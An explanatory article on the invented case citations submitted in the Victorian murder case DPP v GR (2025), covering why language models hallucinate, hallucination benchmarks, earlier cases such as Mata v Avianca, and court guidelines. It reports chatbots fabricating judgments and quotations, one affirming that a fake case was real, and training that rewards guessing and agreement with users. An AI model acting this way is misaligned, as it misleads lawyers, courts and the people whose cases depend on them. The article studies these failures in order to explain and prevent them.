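# Fabricated AI citations in an Australian murder case (Director of Public Prosecutions v GR, 2025)

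## Legal citations and why language models invent them

On 13 August 2025 Rishi Nathwani KC, the senior barrister defending a boy charged with murder, apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, for written arguments containing court decisions and quotations that AI had invented. Justice James Elliott gave judgment in the case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*, the next day. Some web pages date the apology to January 2026, but they repeat a wire story that Euronews (2025) ran on 15 August 2025.

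A fabricated citation is a reference, in AI-generated text, to a decision, statute or passage that does not exist. Generative AI is software that produces text or other content in response to a prompt. Fabricated citations are one form of hallucination, in which a language model presents false content as fact. According to CBS News' *Lawyer apologizes for fake quotes, fabricated judgments generated by AI*, the court documents in *GR* do not name the system that the defence used. But language models in general are prone to hallucination, and researchers understand its causes fairly well.

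### The lawyers and the judge

Victoria divides legal work between solicitors and barristers. The instructing solicitor runs the client's case, engages the barristers and usually files the documents. Barristers, also called counsel, advise on the law and argue in court. King's Counsel (KC) is a title for senior barristers. A KC often appears with a junior, meaning a barrister without the title, however experienced. *Judge sprays lawyers for filing error-riddled AI papers during murder hearing* reports that Nathwani led the defence as senior counsel, with a junior barrister. A firm of solicitors instructed them. The prosecutor is a barrister who acts for the Director of Public Prosecutions, the independent official who brings serious charges in the state's name. The Director also has solicitors.

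Submissions are written arguments, on the law or the facts, that a party gives to the judge. They are not evidence. A typical paragraph states a legal proposition and cites an authority, which is a court decision or statute that supports it. The false material in *GR* first reached the judge in joint submissions, which put forward the agreed position of prosecution and defence.

Authorities matter because Australian courts follow precedent. A trial judge must apply what the High Court of Australia and the state's Court of Appeal have decided, and will normally follow other judges of the same court unless convinced that they were wrong. One decision directly on the point can end an argument. Finding it is mostly the parties' job. Judges have full lists of cases and few associates, so they test what counsel bring rather than research every question themselves. An invented decision that went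 unnoticed could enter the judge's reasons, and later lawyers could cite those reasons in good faith. *Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI* (Meredith, 2025) reprints the passage in which Elliott called the court's ability to rely on counsel's accuracy "fundamental to the due administration of justice".

That reliance rests on the duty of candour, a lawyer's duty to be truthful with the court and not to mislead it. A barrister who knows of a binding decision that hurts the client's case must tell the judge about it, even if the other side has missed it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* notes that lawyers' obligations in Victoria come from the Legal Profession Uniform Law and from conduct rules for barristers and solicitors. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) has since stated in a practice note (a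 court's published directions on how to conduct cases before it) that the duty applies to legal work done with AI. An honest mistake can mislead a judge as much as a lie can, so candour depends in practice on checking in an original source that an authority exists, contains the words quoted from it and supports the point.

### The parts of a citation

The judgment in *GR* is cited as [2025] VSC 490, which gives the year of the decision, the court (VSC is the Supreme Court of Victoria) and the judgment's number in that court's sequence for the year. Lawyers call this form "medium neutral" because it isn't tied to a publisher or printed series and works in any database. Paragraph numbers can follow the citation, and Elliott's remarks on AI are at paragraphs 61 to 80. Other courts use other codes, such as HCA for the High Court of Australia and VSCA for Victoria's Court of Appeal.

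This format is very regular, which helps readers but also makes it easy to imitate. Any citation with a recent year, the right capital letters and a number in the hundreds will look correct. Citations have no equivalent of the check digit in a bank card number, which lets a website reject most typing errors without contacting the bank. The only way to learn whether number 490 belongs to *GR*, to another case or to none is to look it up. Case names are nearly as predictable. In a serious criminal case, the first half is often "Director of Public Prosecutions", and the second half is a surname or, where the law protects a person's identity, a set of initials. An invented name may also come with a number that exists, so that the citation leads to a real judgment in a different case.

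### How a model writes a case that does not exist

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* reported, after consultation with professional bodies, legal aid lawyers and prosecutors, that Victorian lawyers widely use AI for legal research. A language model on its own, however, does not do research.

The model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks. In training, developers run it over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. When someone types a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text. This process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. The Supreme Court of Victoria similarly describes AI output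 to its users as a statistical prediction of the most likely combination of words.

Suppose a user asks a language model for Victorian authority on whether a court may remand a child to a youth justice centre, which was roughly the legal question in *GR*. If the right decision appears many times in the training text, the model will assign high probabilities to its name and number and will probably reproduce them correctly. If the decision appears once or not at all, the model spreads the probabilities over many candidates but still generates text. A name has to follow "Director of Public Prosecutions v", and some names are likelier than others. The model then adds a bracket, a recent year, the letters VSC (because the request concerned Victoria) and some digits. Each token fits the ones before it, but the name, the year and the number may come from three different cases or from no case.

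Language models produce quotations in the same way. After the words "as the court said in that case" and an opening quotation mark, the most likely continuation is a sentence in the style of a judge, because the training text contains many examples of that style. The model does not check a record of decided cases at any point. The same calculation produces both remembered and invented quotations, and they look alike on the page.

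### Why training and grading favour guesses

That account explains how a model can invent a case, but not why it does so instead of answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, attributes this to how models are trained and how they are graded.

In one small trial, the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of their own number. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right. One placed the degree at Harvard in 2005, but Kalai earned it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. A dissertation reference has a title, a university and a year, so these errors closely resemble fabricated citations. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It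 gave three different dates, all wrong.

The first part of the argument compares writing with a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

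error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so that fraction is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies at the threshold. It tends to be small after the first stage of training because the training objective reduces it. So if a model fits its training text well but cannot distinguish true from false statements of some kind, it will generate false statements of that kind, even if the training text contains no errors.

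Such a sorter cannot reliably judge some facts because no pattern connects them. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can learn it only from the training text. The paper shows that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the number of things seen only once in it. Models seldom make errors on facts that the training text repeats very often, such as Einstein's birthday.

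The paper does not discuss case law, but the resemblance is strong. Knowing that a case concerns remand does not help predict that its judgment will be number 490. Later judgments repeatedly cite the leading High Court decisions, whereas a ruling on a narrow point of Victorian procedure may appear only once or twice. A model is therefore likely to be accurate on famous cases and to invent most on obscure ones, where a lawyer most wants help. That would also produce a dangerous mixture of real and false citations in a single document. In *GR*, the defence told the judge that they had checked the early citations, found them accurate, and wrongly assumed the later ones were too. This fits the expected pattern, though a single case is weak evidence for it.

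Developers could in principle correct this at the second stage, known as post-training, by teaching the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher average score than abstaining.

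Two models might each know the answers to 60 questions on a 100-question test. One writes "I don't know" for the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses all 40, gets 4 right by luck, and scores 64. The guessing model ranks higher, even though it gave 36 false answers and the cautious one gave none.

If each wrong answer loses a point, the 10% guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, the guessing model's score drops to 28, and the cautious model's stays at 60. A much smaller penalty would also discourage the guess, because a 10% guess lowers the expected score once the penalty exceeds a ninth of a point. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (For 0.75 the paper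 mistakenly prints 2; the formula gives 3.) To make a model cite a case only when it is 99% sure, a grader would have to deduct 99 points per error, which suggests how far ordinary grading is from the standards of a court.

The researchers examined ten widely used tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit. This establishes that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much hallucination it causes, because the paper reports no experiment comparing models trained under different grading.

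*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so post-training on their ratings rewards agreement. This is a concern for a lawyer who asks for authority supporting a position already taken. The second is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which otherwise returned "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output, while Kalai and colleagues allow abstention. The second definition is more useful for court work, because a gap in a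 draft does not mislead the judge. *The System Hallucination Scale* also notes that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which is some evidence that abstention is achievable.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, in which a model gets difficult factual questions that call for short, exact answers. The model has no search tool or documents, and it is told to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Law is one of six subject areas, and one sample question calls for the name of a 2020 Privy Council decision on remoteness of damage in contract, a request close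 to what a barrister might type. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model gets the current version's 3,000 questions once, still without tools.

The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not have the answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest effort setting, which allows the most computation per question. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's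 Gemini 4 Argon. Changing the effort setting alone can change the rate. Carbon scores 4% at medium effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

These rates leave out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, which comes to fewer than 5 false answers per 100 questions. For Opus 5.5, the firm published a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 48. Together with the 50% rate, that implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. So Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but also gave nearly four times as many false answers.

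Hallucination rates among leading models of the same season range from 4% to 59%, which suggests that invention is not an unavoidable feature of the technology. Wider knowledge does not cure it either, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra did. This fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that training can strengthen or weaken a model's habit of guessing. The firm's general ranking of models now partly reflects their remedy, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under those weights, the cautious model in the earlier example would earn 11 points and the guessing one 6.4.

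The figures are a reason for caution in legal work, but little more. They pool six subjects, and Jackson and colleagues found that different companies' models led in different subjects, so the ranking might change for law alone, and even more for Victorian criminal procedure. The questions are short, and the instructions in the original design encourage models to abstain. A request to draft submissions with supporting authorities discourages abstention, because a draft without authorities looks like a failure to do the task. The rate of invention in drafting could be higher or lower than these figures.

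Results also depend heavily on who sets the test. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, it first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%, changed it to 2% within hours, and changed it again later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 50% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Rates this far apart cannot be measures of the same thing, so a hallucination rate is close to useless without a description of the test.

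### What searching a database fixes

Artificial Analysis tests models without search, but lawyers can use tools that search. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software turns the user's question into a search, runs it on a database of judgments and statutes, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model writes its answer. This removes much of the problem described so far, because the name and number of a case can come straight from the database record, a link can take the lawyer to the judgment, and software can reject any citation that matches no record. Several studies have shown that search reduces hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues accept this.

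They also explain why search does not cure the problem. When a search finds nothing useful, the grading still rewards a guess. The search may also be poor, because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model needs some knowledge of a field, such as its abbreviations, to search it well. Even after a good search, the model still writes its summary by predicting likely words.

That last weakness produces real cases cited for points they do not support. A judgment usually sets out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a summary can present that argument as the ruling. It can also quote a dissenting judge as if he spoke for the majority, rely on a decision that an appeal court has since overturned, or take a rule from New South Wales that rests on a different statute. In each instance the database has supplied a genuine citation. Kalai and colleagues give a very simple example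 of a model making an error even though the prompt contains all the information it needs. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, when the correct answer is 1. A newer model that reasons step by step counted correctly, so better models do reduce such errors, but summarising an eighty-paragraph judgment accurately is much harder than counting letters in a word.

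A misdescribed case is harder to catch than an invented one, because looking it up confirms that it exists and only reading it reveals the error. The Supreme Court of Victoria therefore tells its users to verify both that a reference exists and that it supports the legal position attributed to it. Both faults occurred in *GR*, where senior counsel conceded in an email to the court that citations did not exist and that the cases referred to did not apply.

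Newer tests of AI on legal tasks have started to disqualify work that contains such errors. Artificial Analysis runs 120 unpublished tasks, covering 24 areas of practice, from a benchmark built by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Three graders mark each piece of work against a list of criteria. In the current version, according to Artificial Analysis, they also compare the work with the task's source documents, and a piece that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This is much closer to a court's standard than a quiz is, because one serious invention outweighs everything else in the work. But checking against the source documents tests whether a system has represented those documents accurately. A barrister preparing submissions on a narrow point of remand law must also find the decision that governs it, or establish that there isn't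 one.

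## Earlier cases and the first court guidelines, 2023 to July 2025

Courts had been dealing with fabricated citations for two years before any reached Justice Elliott in *GR*. A Victorian lawyer who followed legal news could have known of a notorious American case, a blunt English warning and several Australian decisions. The Supreme Court of Victoria had also published guidelines on AI more than a year earlier.

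### Mata v Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that gives passengers two years to sue. To avoid dismissal, Mata's lawyers needed legal authority that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

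Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised for about thirty years, always in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". Castel (2023) traced his prompts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it gave a general answer without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases. He worded each of these requests as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT made them up.

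Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

Avianca's lawyers looked the cases up and told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of them, listing seven. Judge Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca submitted what he said were decisions, or parts of decisions, from an online database, attached to a sworn statement that Schwartz had written. Several were further output from ChatGPT. One, *Varghese v China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over one man's death and became another man's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight. It carried the names of three real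 judges, one of whom sat on another court, and the docket number of a different case. Schwartz did not admit to using ChatGPT until 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Schwartz and LoDuca eventually accepted that six of the decisions were invented.

Castel punished the lawyers for bad faith, not for using AI. He wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The law required him to find bad faith, rather than just sloppy research, because the court had raised the matter itself instead of acting on a request from Avianca. Bad faith could include deliberately avoiding the truth, and he found it mostly in what the lawyers did after they had reason for doubt. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. He later described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research, when it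 was the only source of his substantive arguments. LoDuca had sworn to a statement he knew nothing about. He had also falsely told the court that he was on vacation to get more time for Schwartz, who was the one away. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a penalty of US$5,000 between them. The sum was small for the misconduct he had found, but the federal rule he applied limits a sanction to what will deter the lawyers and others like them from repeating it. He gave weight to their remorse, their clean records, the lack of any financial motive, the heavy publicity and the training the firm had already arranged. Avianca had not asked for its legal costs. He also ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge falsely identified as the author of a fake decision.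 He refused to make them apologise because a compelled apology would not be sincere.

The case showed any lawyer reading about it in Melbourne that a chatbot can invent a judgment, including the judges and docket number, and will say the judgment is real when asked. When Schwartz typed "Is Varghese a real case", ChatGPT answered that it was. Schwartz could say that he had never imagined this, but two years of reporting on *Mata* made that excuse much harder for anyone else to use.

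### The English warning

On 6 June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two unrelated cases that other judges had referred to it. Sharp (2025) gave the court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. English decisions do not bind Australian courts, but Australian judges often find them persuasive, and both countries have a similar division between barristers and solicitors.

In the first case, a homeless man challenged a London council's failure to house him. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. One had the citation number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor queried the cases, the law centre that had instructed the barrister asked her for copies. She supplied none, but drafted a reply calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors", and the law centre sent it as its own. She denied using AI for the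 work. Sharp thought that either the barrister had included false citations on purpose, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. The court did not decide which, so AI fabrication was not proven in *Ayinde*, although people often cite it as an example.

The second case, a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank, was clearer. The client had done legal research with publicly available AI tools, among other sources, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others did not contain the words quoted or support the point they were cited for. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge deciding the application. Sharp took this as a sign that the solicitor had not meant to deceive the court, because an attempt to deceive the judge that way was bound to fail.

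The court held that a lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as an official database of judgments. It applied the same duty to a lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research, as can happen when one lawyer drafts a document and another files it. The law centre's chief executive said his staff did not check counsel's citations because it had not occurred to them that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist.

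Sharp then went through what a court can do about it. Besides an ordinary costs order, the judgment covers these responses:

| Response | When it is appropriate, according to Sharp |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Seldom enough by itself; only exceptional circumstances would justify stopping there |
| Personal costs order (a "wasted costs order" in England) | The lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused a party needless expense, and the order would be just |
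| Striking out the case | Available in principle; a judge had just done it to an appellant who cited 25 non-existent cases |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
| Proceedings for contempt of court | The lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true; the maximum is two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | The most serious cases, where someone deliberately used false material to interfere with justice; the maximum is life imprisonment |

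The most severe responses on the list drew attention, but few lawyers who rely on a chatbot will face them, because negligence does not amount to contempt. An honest but careless lawyer should expect a referral. The court's response depends on the facts, and Sharp's list of relevant factors includes how the false material came before the court, whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, and how much time and money others lost.

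An earlier judge had already ordered the barrister in *Ayinde* and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and wanted the regulators to look at the matter. Sharp found sufficient grounds to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to, partly because she was so junior and partly because those proceedings could not examine how others had trained and supervised her. The court said this decision was not a precedent. It referred her to the barristers' regulator and both solicitors to the solicitors' regulator, and cleared a paralegal who had passed every query to the people responsible.

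Sharp quoted warnings to English lawyers from the bar's professional body and both regulators, all published by January 2024, and concluded that guidance alone does not solve the problem. The court told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, and said that future hearings could examine whether they had done so.

### Two Australian cases with different outcomes

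Australian judges were reaching their own answers, and they did not all reach the same one.

*Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)*, decided on 31 January 2025, concerned a solicitor whose client was challenging a tribunal's decision in the Federal Circuit and Family Court. The solicitor had filed submissions containing court decisions that did not exist and quotations that the tribunal had never written, all supplied by ChatGPT. The invented quotations are the stranger error, since anyone preparing the case had reason to consult the decision under challenge. *Senior Practitioner Referred to Regulator for Incorporating Fake AI Generated Decisions*, published in Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland bar, reprints part of the solicitor's mitigation, which was that he was at the end of his career and had suffered a range of health problems. Judge Skaros still referred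 him to the regulator, considering it in the public interest for the regulator to know about such conduct as more lawyers used these tools.

*Murray* was a native title claim, in which Aboriginal claimants ask the Federal Court to recognise their traditional rights to land. The false references were to anthropological and historical papers, not to court decisions. Murphy (2025), in *Murray v State of Victoria*, recounts that a junior solicitor at the claimants' firm, Massar Briggs Law, was writing footnotes away from the office, without the firm's copies of the documents she needed to cite. She searched for them on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and after some thought used the first result each time. She later reused many of these footnotes in a second document and added new ones in the same way. Another organisation in the case, First Nations Legal & Research Services,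 then had to provide copies of the papers. Its staff spent substantial time searching and concluded that most did not exist.

When the junior solicitor tried to repeat her searches, she got different results and could not explain why. Murphy thought it likely that generative AI "possibly associated with Google Scholar" had produced the references, but this was an inference because nobody reproduced the error. Unlike *Mata*, the case points to the risk that a lawyer may get AI output from something that looks like an ordinary search engine. The barrister in *Ayinde* had raised a similar possibility about the summaries that appear above search results, but without evidence that her five cases came from one.

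Murphy ordered the firm to pay, on an indemnity basis, the other parties' costs of dealing with the false references. An indemnity order covers more of what a party actually spent than an ordinary costs order. He did not refer anyone to the regulator or name the junior solicitor. He considered publishing the reasons censure enough. He had made the order in April 2025 without publishing his reasons. He published them on 2 July because conversations with colleagues suggested that false citations were a growing problem.

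Several facts help to explain why the *Valu* solicitor was referred to the regulator and the junior solicitor in *Murray* was not. The *Valu* solicitor was experienced and took his material from a chatbot. The junior solicitor had a restricted practising certificate and used a search tool that had worked well for her at university. Her false footnotes misdescribed research, some of which was in the firm's office, whereas the *Valu* submissions cited invented law to a judge. Murphy also partly blamed the firm's principal, who had no system for checking her work. A personal costs order made the firm itself compensate the people who had lost time.

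Remorse does not explain the different outcomes. Murphy noted that Massar Briggs Law had dealt with the problem as soon as it learned of it, and that its apologies seemed genuine. But he also described the 2024 case of *Dayal*, in which a judge accepted a solicitor's apology as genuine and still referred him to the Victorian regulator. Murphy's reasons do not cite *Valu*. Some of the difference is probably because the two judges used a wide discretion differently. Under Sharp's approach, a referral would have been likely in *Murray* as well.

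All of these judges treated the failure to check as the fault, so a lawyer in July 2025 could predict the standard, though the consequence of breaching it was hard to predict. Murphy wrote that it was now widely known that generative AI can fabricate, and that lawyers must use proper safeguards to verify what it produces.

### The Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines

Elliott's own court, the Supreme Court of Victoria, had also issued *Guidelines for Litigants* in May 2024. They addressed both lawyers and self-represented litigants (people who conduct a case without a lawyer). The County Court adopted them. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the Magistrates' Court and the Children's Court did not.

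The Victorian guidelines carried no penalties of their own, and the court replaced them with a practice note in 2026. The Supreme Court of New South Wales had already issued a practice note with firmer restrictions, which took effect in February 2025. But the Victorian guidelines did tie any use of AI to binding obligations, through the duty of candour and, where it applied, the Civil Procedure Act 2010, under which lawyers and parties represent that their documents have a proper basis. That Act governs civil cases, so in a murder case the duty of candour was the main obligation that applied.

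The guidelines begin with the principle that anyone using an AI tool in a case should understand how it works and its limits, and should know that information typed into an outside program may not stay confidential. In support, the court noted that language models do not produce their output by reasoning and are not a legal research tool. Anyone who understood that last point would not have asked a general chatbot for authorities, or at least would have checked its answer before using it.

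A party's use of AI must also not mislead anyone in the case, even indirectly, about what work was done or what the program produced. The court concluded from this that the parties and their lawyers should ordinarily tell each other when AI has helped with a legal task. They should also tell the judge where appropriate, for instance when the judge needs to know a document's origin to decide how much weight to give it. Telling the other side is useful because an opponent who knows that AI helped to write a document has a reason to check its citations before the judge relies on them.

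The Supreme Court of Victoria cautiously favoured specialised legal tools, which it said "appear more likely" to be useful and reliable than general-purpose ones. It said public programs such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini are more likely to produce inaccurate results. The comparison was reasonable, but a busy reader may remember it as an assurance that specialised tools are reliable. Tools that search a database can still misdescribe real cases, and the court's instruction to check AI-generated text made no exception for them.

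That instruction came with a list of five faults to look for:

- Text may be out of date, because the model's training stopped before a recent decision or change in the law.
- It may be incomplete, leaving out arguments that a party has to make or points that a summary should contain.
- It may be wrong in fact or law, and here the court expressly mentioned users who had suffered from relying on "made-up cases or incorrect legal propositions".
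- It may not apply in Victoria, if the training data came from places with different laws and procedures.
- It may be biased in ways that the user cannot see.

Reading every cited decision would do little for an omission, which a lawyer can find only by knowing the subject or researching it independently.

Under the guidelines, whoever signs a document, files it or relies on its contents remains responsible for its accuracy. Anyone who signs a document for filing, individually or for a firm, represents that the people who prepared it consider it accurate and complete. Blaming errors on an AI tool that helped write the document is unlikely to be an adequate answer. This wording covers both a solicitor who files a barrister's draft and the barrister who argues from it. It does not specify who should check the document or require a record of the check, so each lawyer on a team could accept responsibility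 in principle and still assume that a colleague had checked it.

### How many lawyers had read them

The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner (VLSB+C), which regulates the state's lawyers, asked about the guidelines in its 2025 census, a few months before the events in *GR*. According to *The 2025 Victorian Lawyer Census Technical Report* (VLSB+C, 2026), the census went by email to all 29,537 holders of a practising certificate and ran from 20 February to 27 March 2025. Participation was voluntary, and 1,887 lawyers (6.4%) answered. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and type of certificate to match the profession as a whole.

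Only 29.1% of respondents had read the court guidelines. VLSB+C's *Generative AI Use in the Legal Profession* (April 2026) adds that a similar share had read the regulator's statement on AI and that 60% had read neither. Yet 95.5% agreed that lawyers have a duty to ensure their use of AI complies with their professional obligations.

In broad terms, nearly all respondents accepted the principle, but most had not looked at what it required in practice. This gap is less damning than it seems, because the survey covered the whole profession, and a lawyer who drafts wills or transfers houses has little reason to read a document about litigation. A lawyer can also know that chatbots invent cases without having read the guidelines, and inaccuracy was among the AI risks that respondents most widely recognised. But they could not easily have worked out the details from general principle, such as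 the expectation that they would ordinarily tell the other side about their use of AI.

The figures for lawyers who used AI in their practice are more worrying, because the advice was meant for them. They made up 36.7% of respondents, and only 38% of them had read the court guidelines, compared with 25% of the others. Of the lawyers who used AI, 76% said they cross-checked the legal accuracy of its output against other sources, and half said they cross-checked specifically for hallucinations. About one in nine reported no checking of any kind. The true figure may well be higher, since these lawyers were describing their own habits to their regulator.

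Barristers and criminal lawyers were among the lightest users of AI, at 14.6% and 20.2%. Light use lowers the chance that any one document contains AI text, but it may also leave a team with less experience of the errors in such text, and a lawyer who never uses AI can still receive a draft from someone who does. Only 6% of users said they prepared court documents with AI. That probably understates its use in litigation, because the survey put submissions in a separate category with contracts and letters of demand, which 17% chose, and 40% used AI for legal research and case analysis.

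These percentages are imprecise because the response rate was so low. Weighting corrects for age, gender and type of certificate, but not for interest in the subject. Lawyers who answer a regulator's email may be more likely than others to read its guidance. If so, the real share who had read the guidelines was below 29%. The survey also closed before *Ayinde* was decided and Murphy published his reasons in *Murray*, so awareness may have grown by July.

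## The murder case and the false submissions, July and August 2025

Prosecution and defence agreed that, because of his mental illness, the boy in *GR* was not guilty of murder. The invented citations concerned only where Victoria could hold him after that verdict, while the court worked out his long-term supervision.

### The charge and the agreed defence

The case arose from the killing of a 41-year-old woman in Abbotsford, an inner suburb of Melbourne, on 5 April 2023. The accused boy was 14 at the time and 16 when Justice Elliott gave judgment. It is illegal to publish his name, so the judgment uses the initials GR.

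Woods reported for the news agency AAP, in *Judge sprays lawyers for filing error-riddled AI papers*, that the prosecution based its case on complicity, alleging that GR had agreed with a co-accused to commit the murder as the first step in a plan to raise an army and take over Australia. In Victoria, a person who joins an agreement to commit a crime can be guilty of it as if he had carried it out himself. The Children's Court of Victoria's *Criminal Division* (2026), a guide to criminal procedure involving children, does not mention complicity and states that GR killed the woman. The difference did not affect the result, because the same defence was open to him either way.

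GR had untreated schizophrenia at the time and believed he was a prophet of God. Two forensic psychiatrists reported on him, and both sides accepted that the evidence established a defence of mental impairment.

That defence comes from the Crimes (Mental Impairment and Unfitness to be Tried) Act 1997, which replaced the old common law defence of insanity. It concerns the defendant's state of mind at the time of the act. (Unfitness to stand trial, the other subject in the Act's title, concerns his state of mind at the trial.) The defence succeeds if a mental impairment had either of two effects:

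- The defendant did not know the nature and quality of what he was doing.
- He did not know that it was wrong. The Act treats this as an inability to consider, with "a moderate degree of sense and composure", whether reasonable people would see the act as wrong.

GR's case fell under the second. A person can know that he is taking part in a killing and still meet that test if delusions prevent him from thinking sensibly about how others would judge it.

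Courts interpret "mental impairment" in line with the older idea of a disease of the mind. In *R v Martin (No 1)* (2005), which the Children's Court of Victoria summarises, a judge held that a psychosis caused by drugs does not qualify without an associated mental illness. Schizophrenia does not raise this difficulty. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant did the act, but judges have differed over whether it must also prove the intention that the crime requires. Nobody had to argue that point in *GR* because of the parties' agreement.

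The law presumes that a defendant was not impaired, so whoever raises the defence must prove it on the balance of probabilities (that it is more likely than not). Agreement between the parties makes this easier, but the evidence must still satisfy the judge. Such agreements are not unusual. The Children's Court's guide lists five other Victorian cases from 2025 where both sides agreed on the defence, four of them involving murder charges.

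When a defendant succeeds, a higher court must either release him unconditionally or declare him liable to supervision, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *An overview of the CMIA* (the CMIA is the 1997 Act). A declaration leads to a supervision order, under which he receives treatment in custody or in the community. The order has no end date and can last for life, although the court sets a time for reviewing it. Adults with a mental illness who are on custodial orders go to Thomas Embling Hospital, a secure psychiatric hospital in Melbourne.

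### The gap in section 24

A judge usually cannot make a supervision order on the day of the verdict, because the court first needs a report on the person and a certificate showing which services are available. Section 24(1) of the 1997 Act sets out what the court may do with the person in the meantime.

That subsection does not mention youth justice centres, where Victoria detains older children. The Act's term for a suitable place of custody is "appropriate place". The Victorian Law Reform Commission's 2014 report on the Act, *Crimes (Mental Impairment and Unfitness to be Tried) Act 1997*, gives the definition as an approved mental health service, a residential treatment facility or a residential institution, none of which is a youth justice centre.

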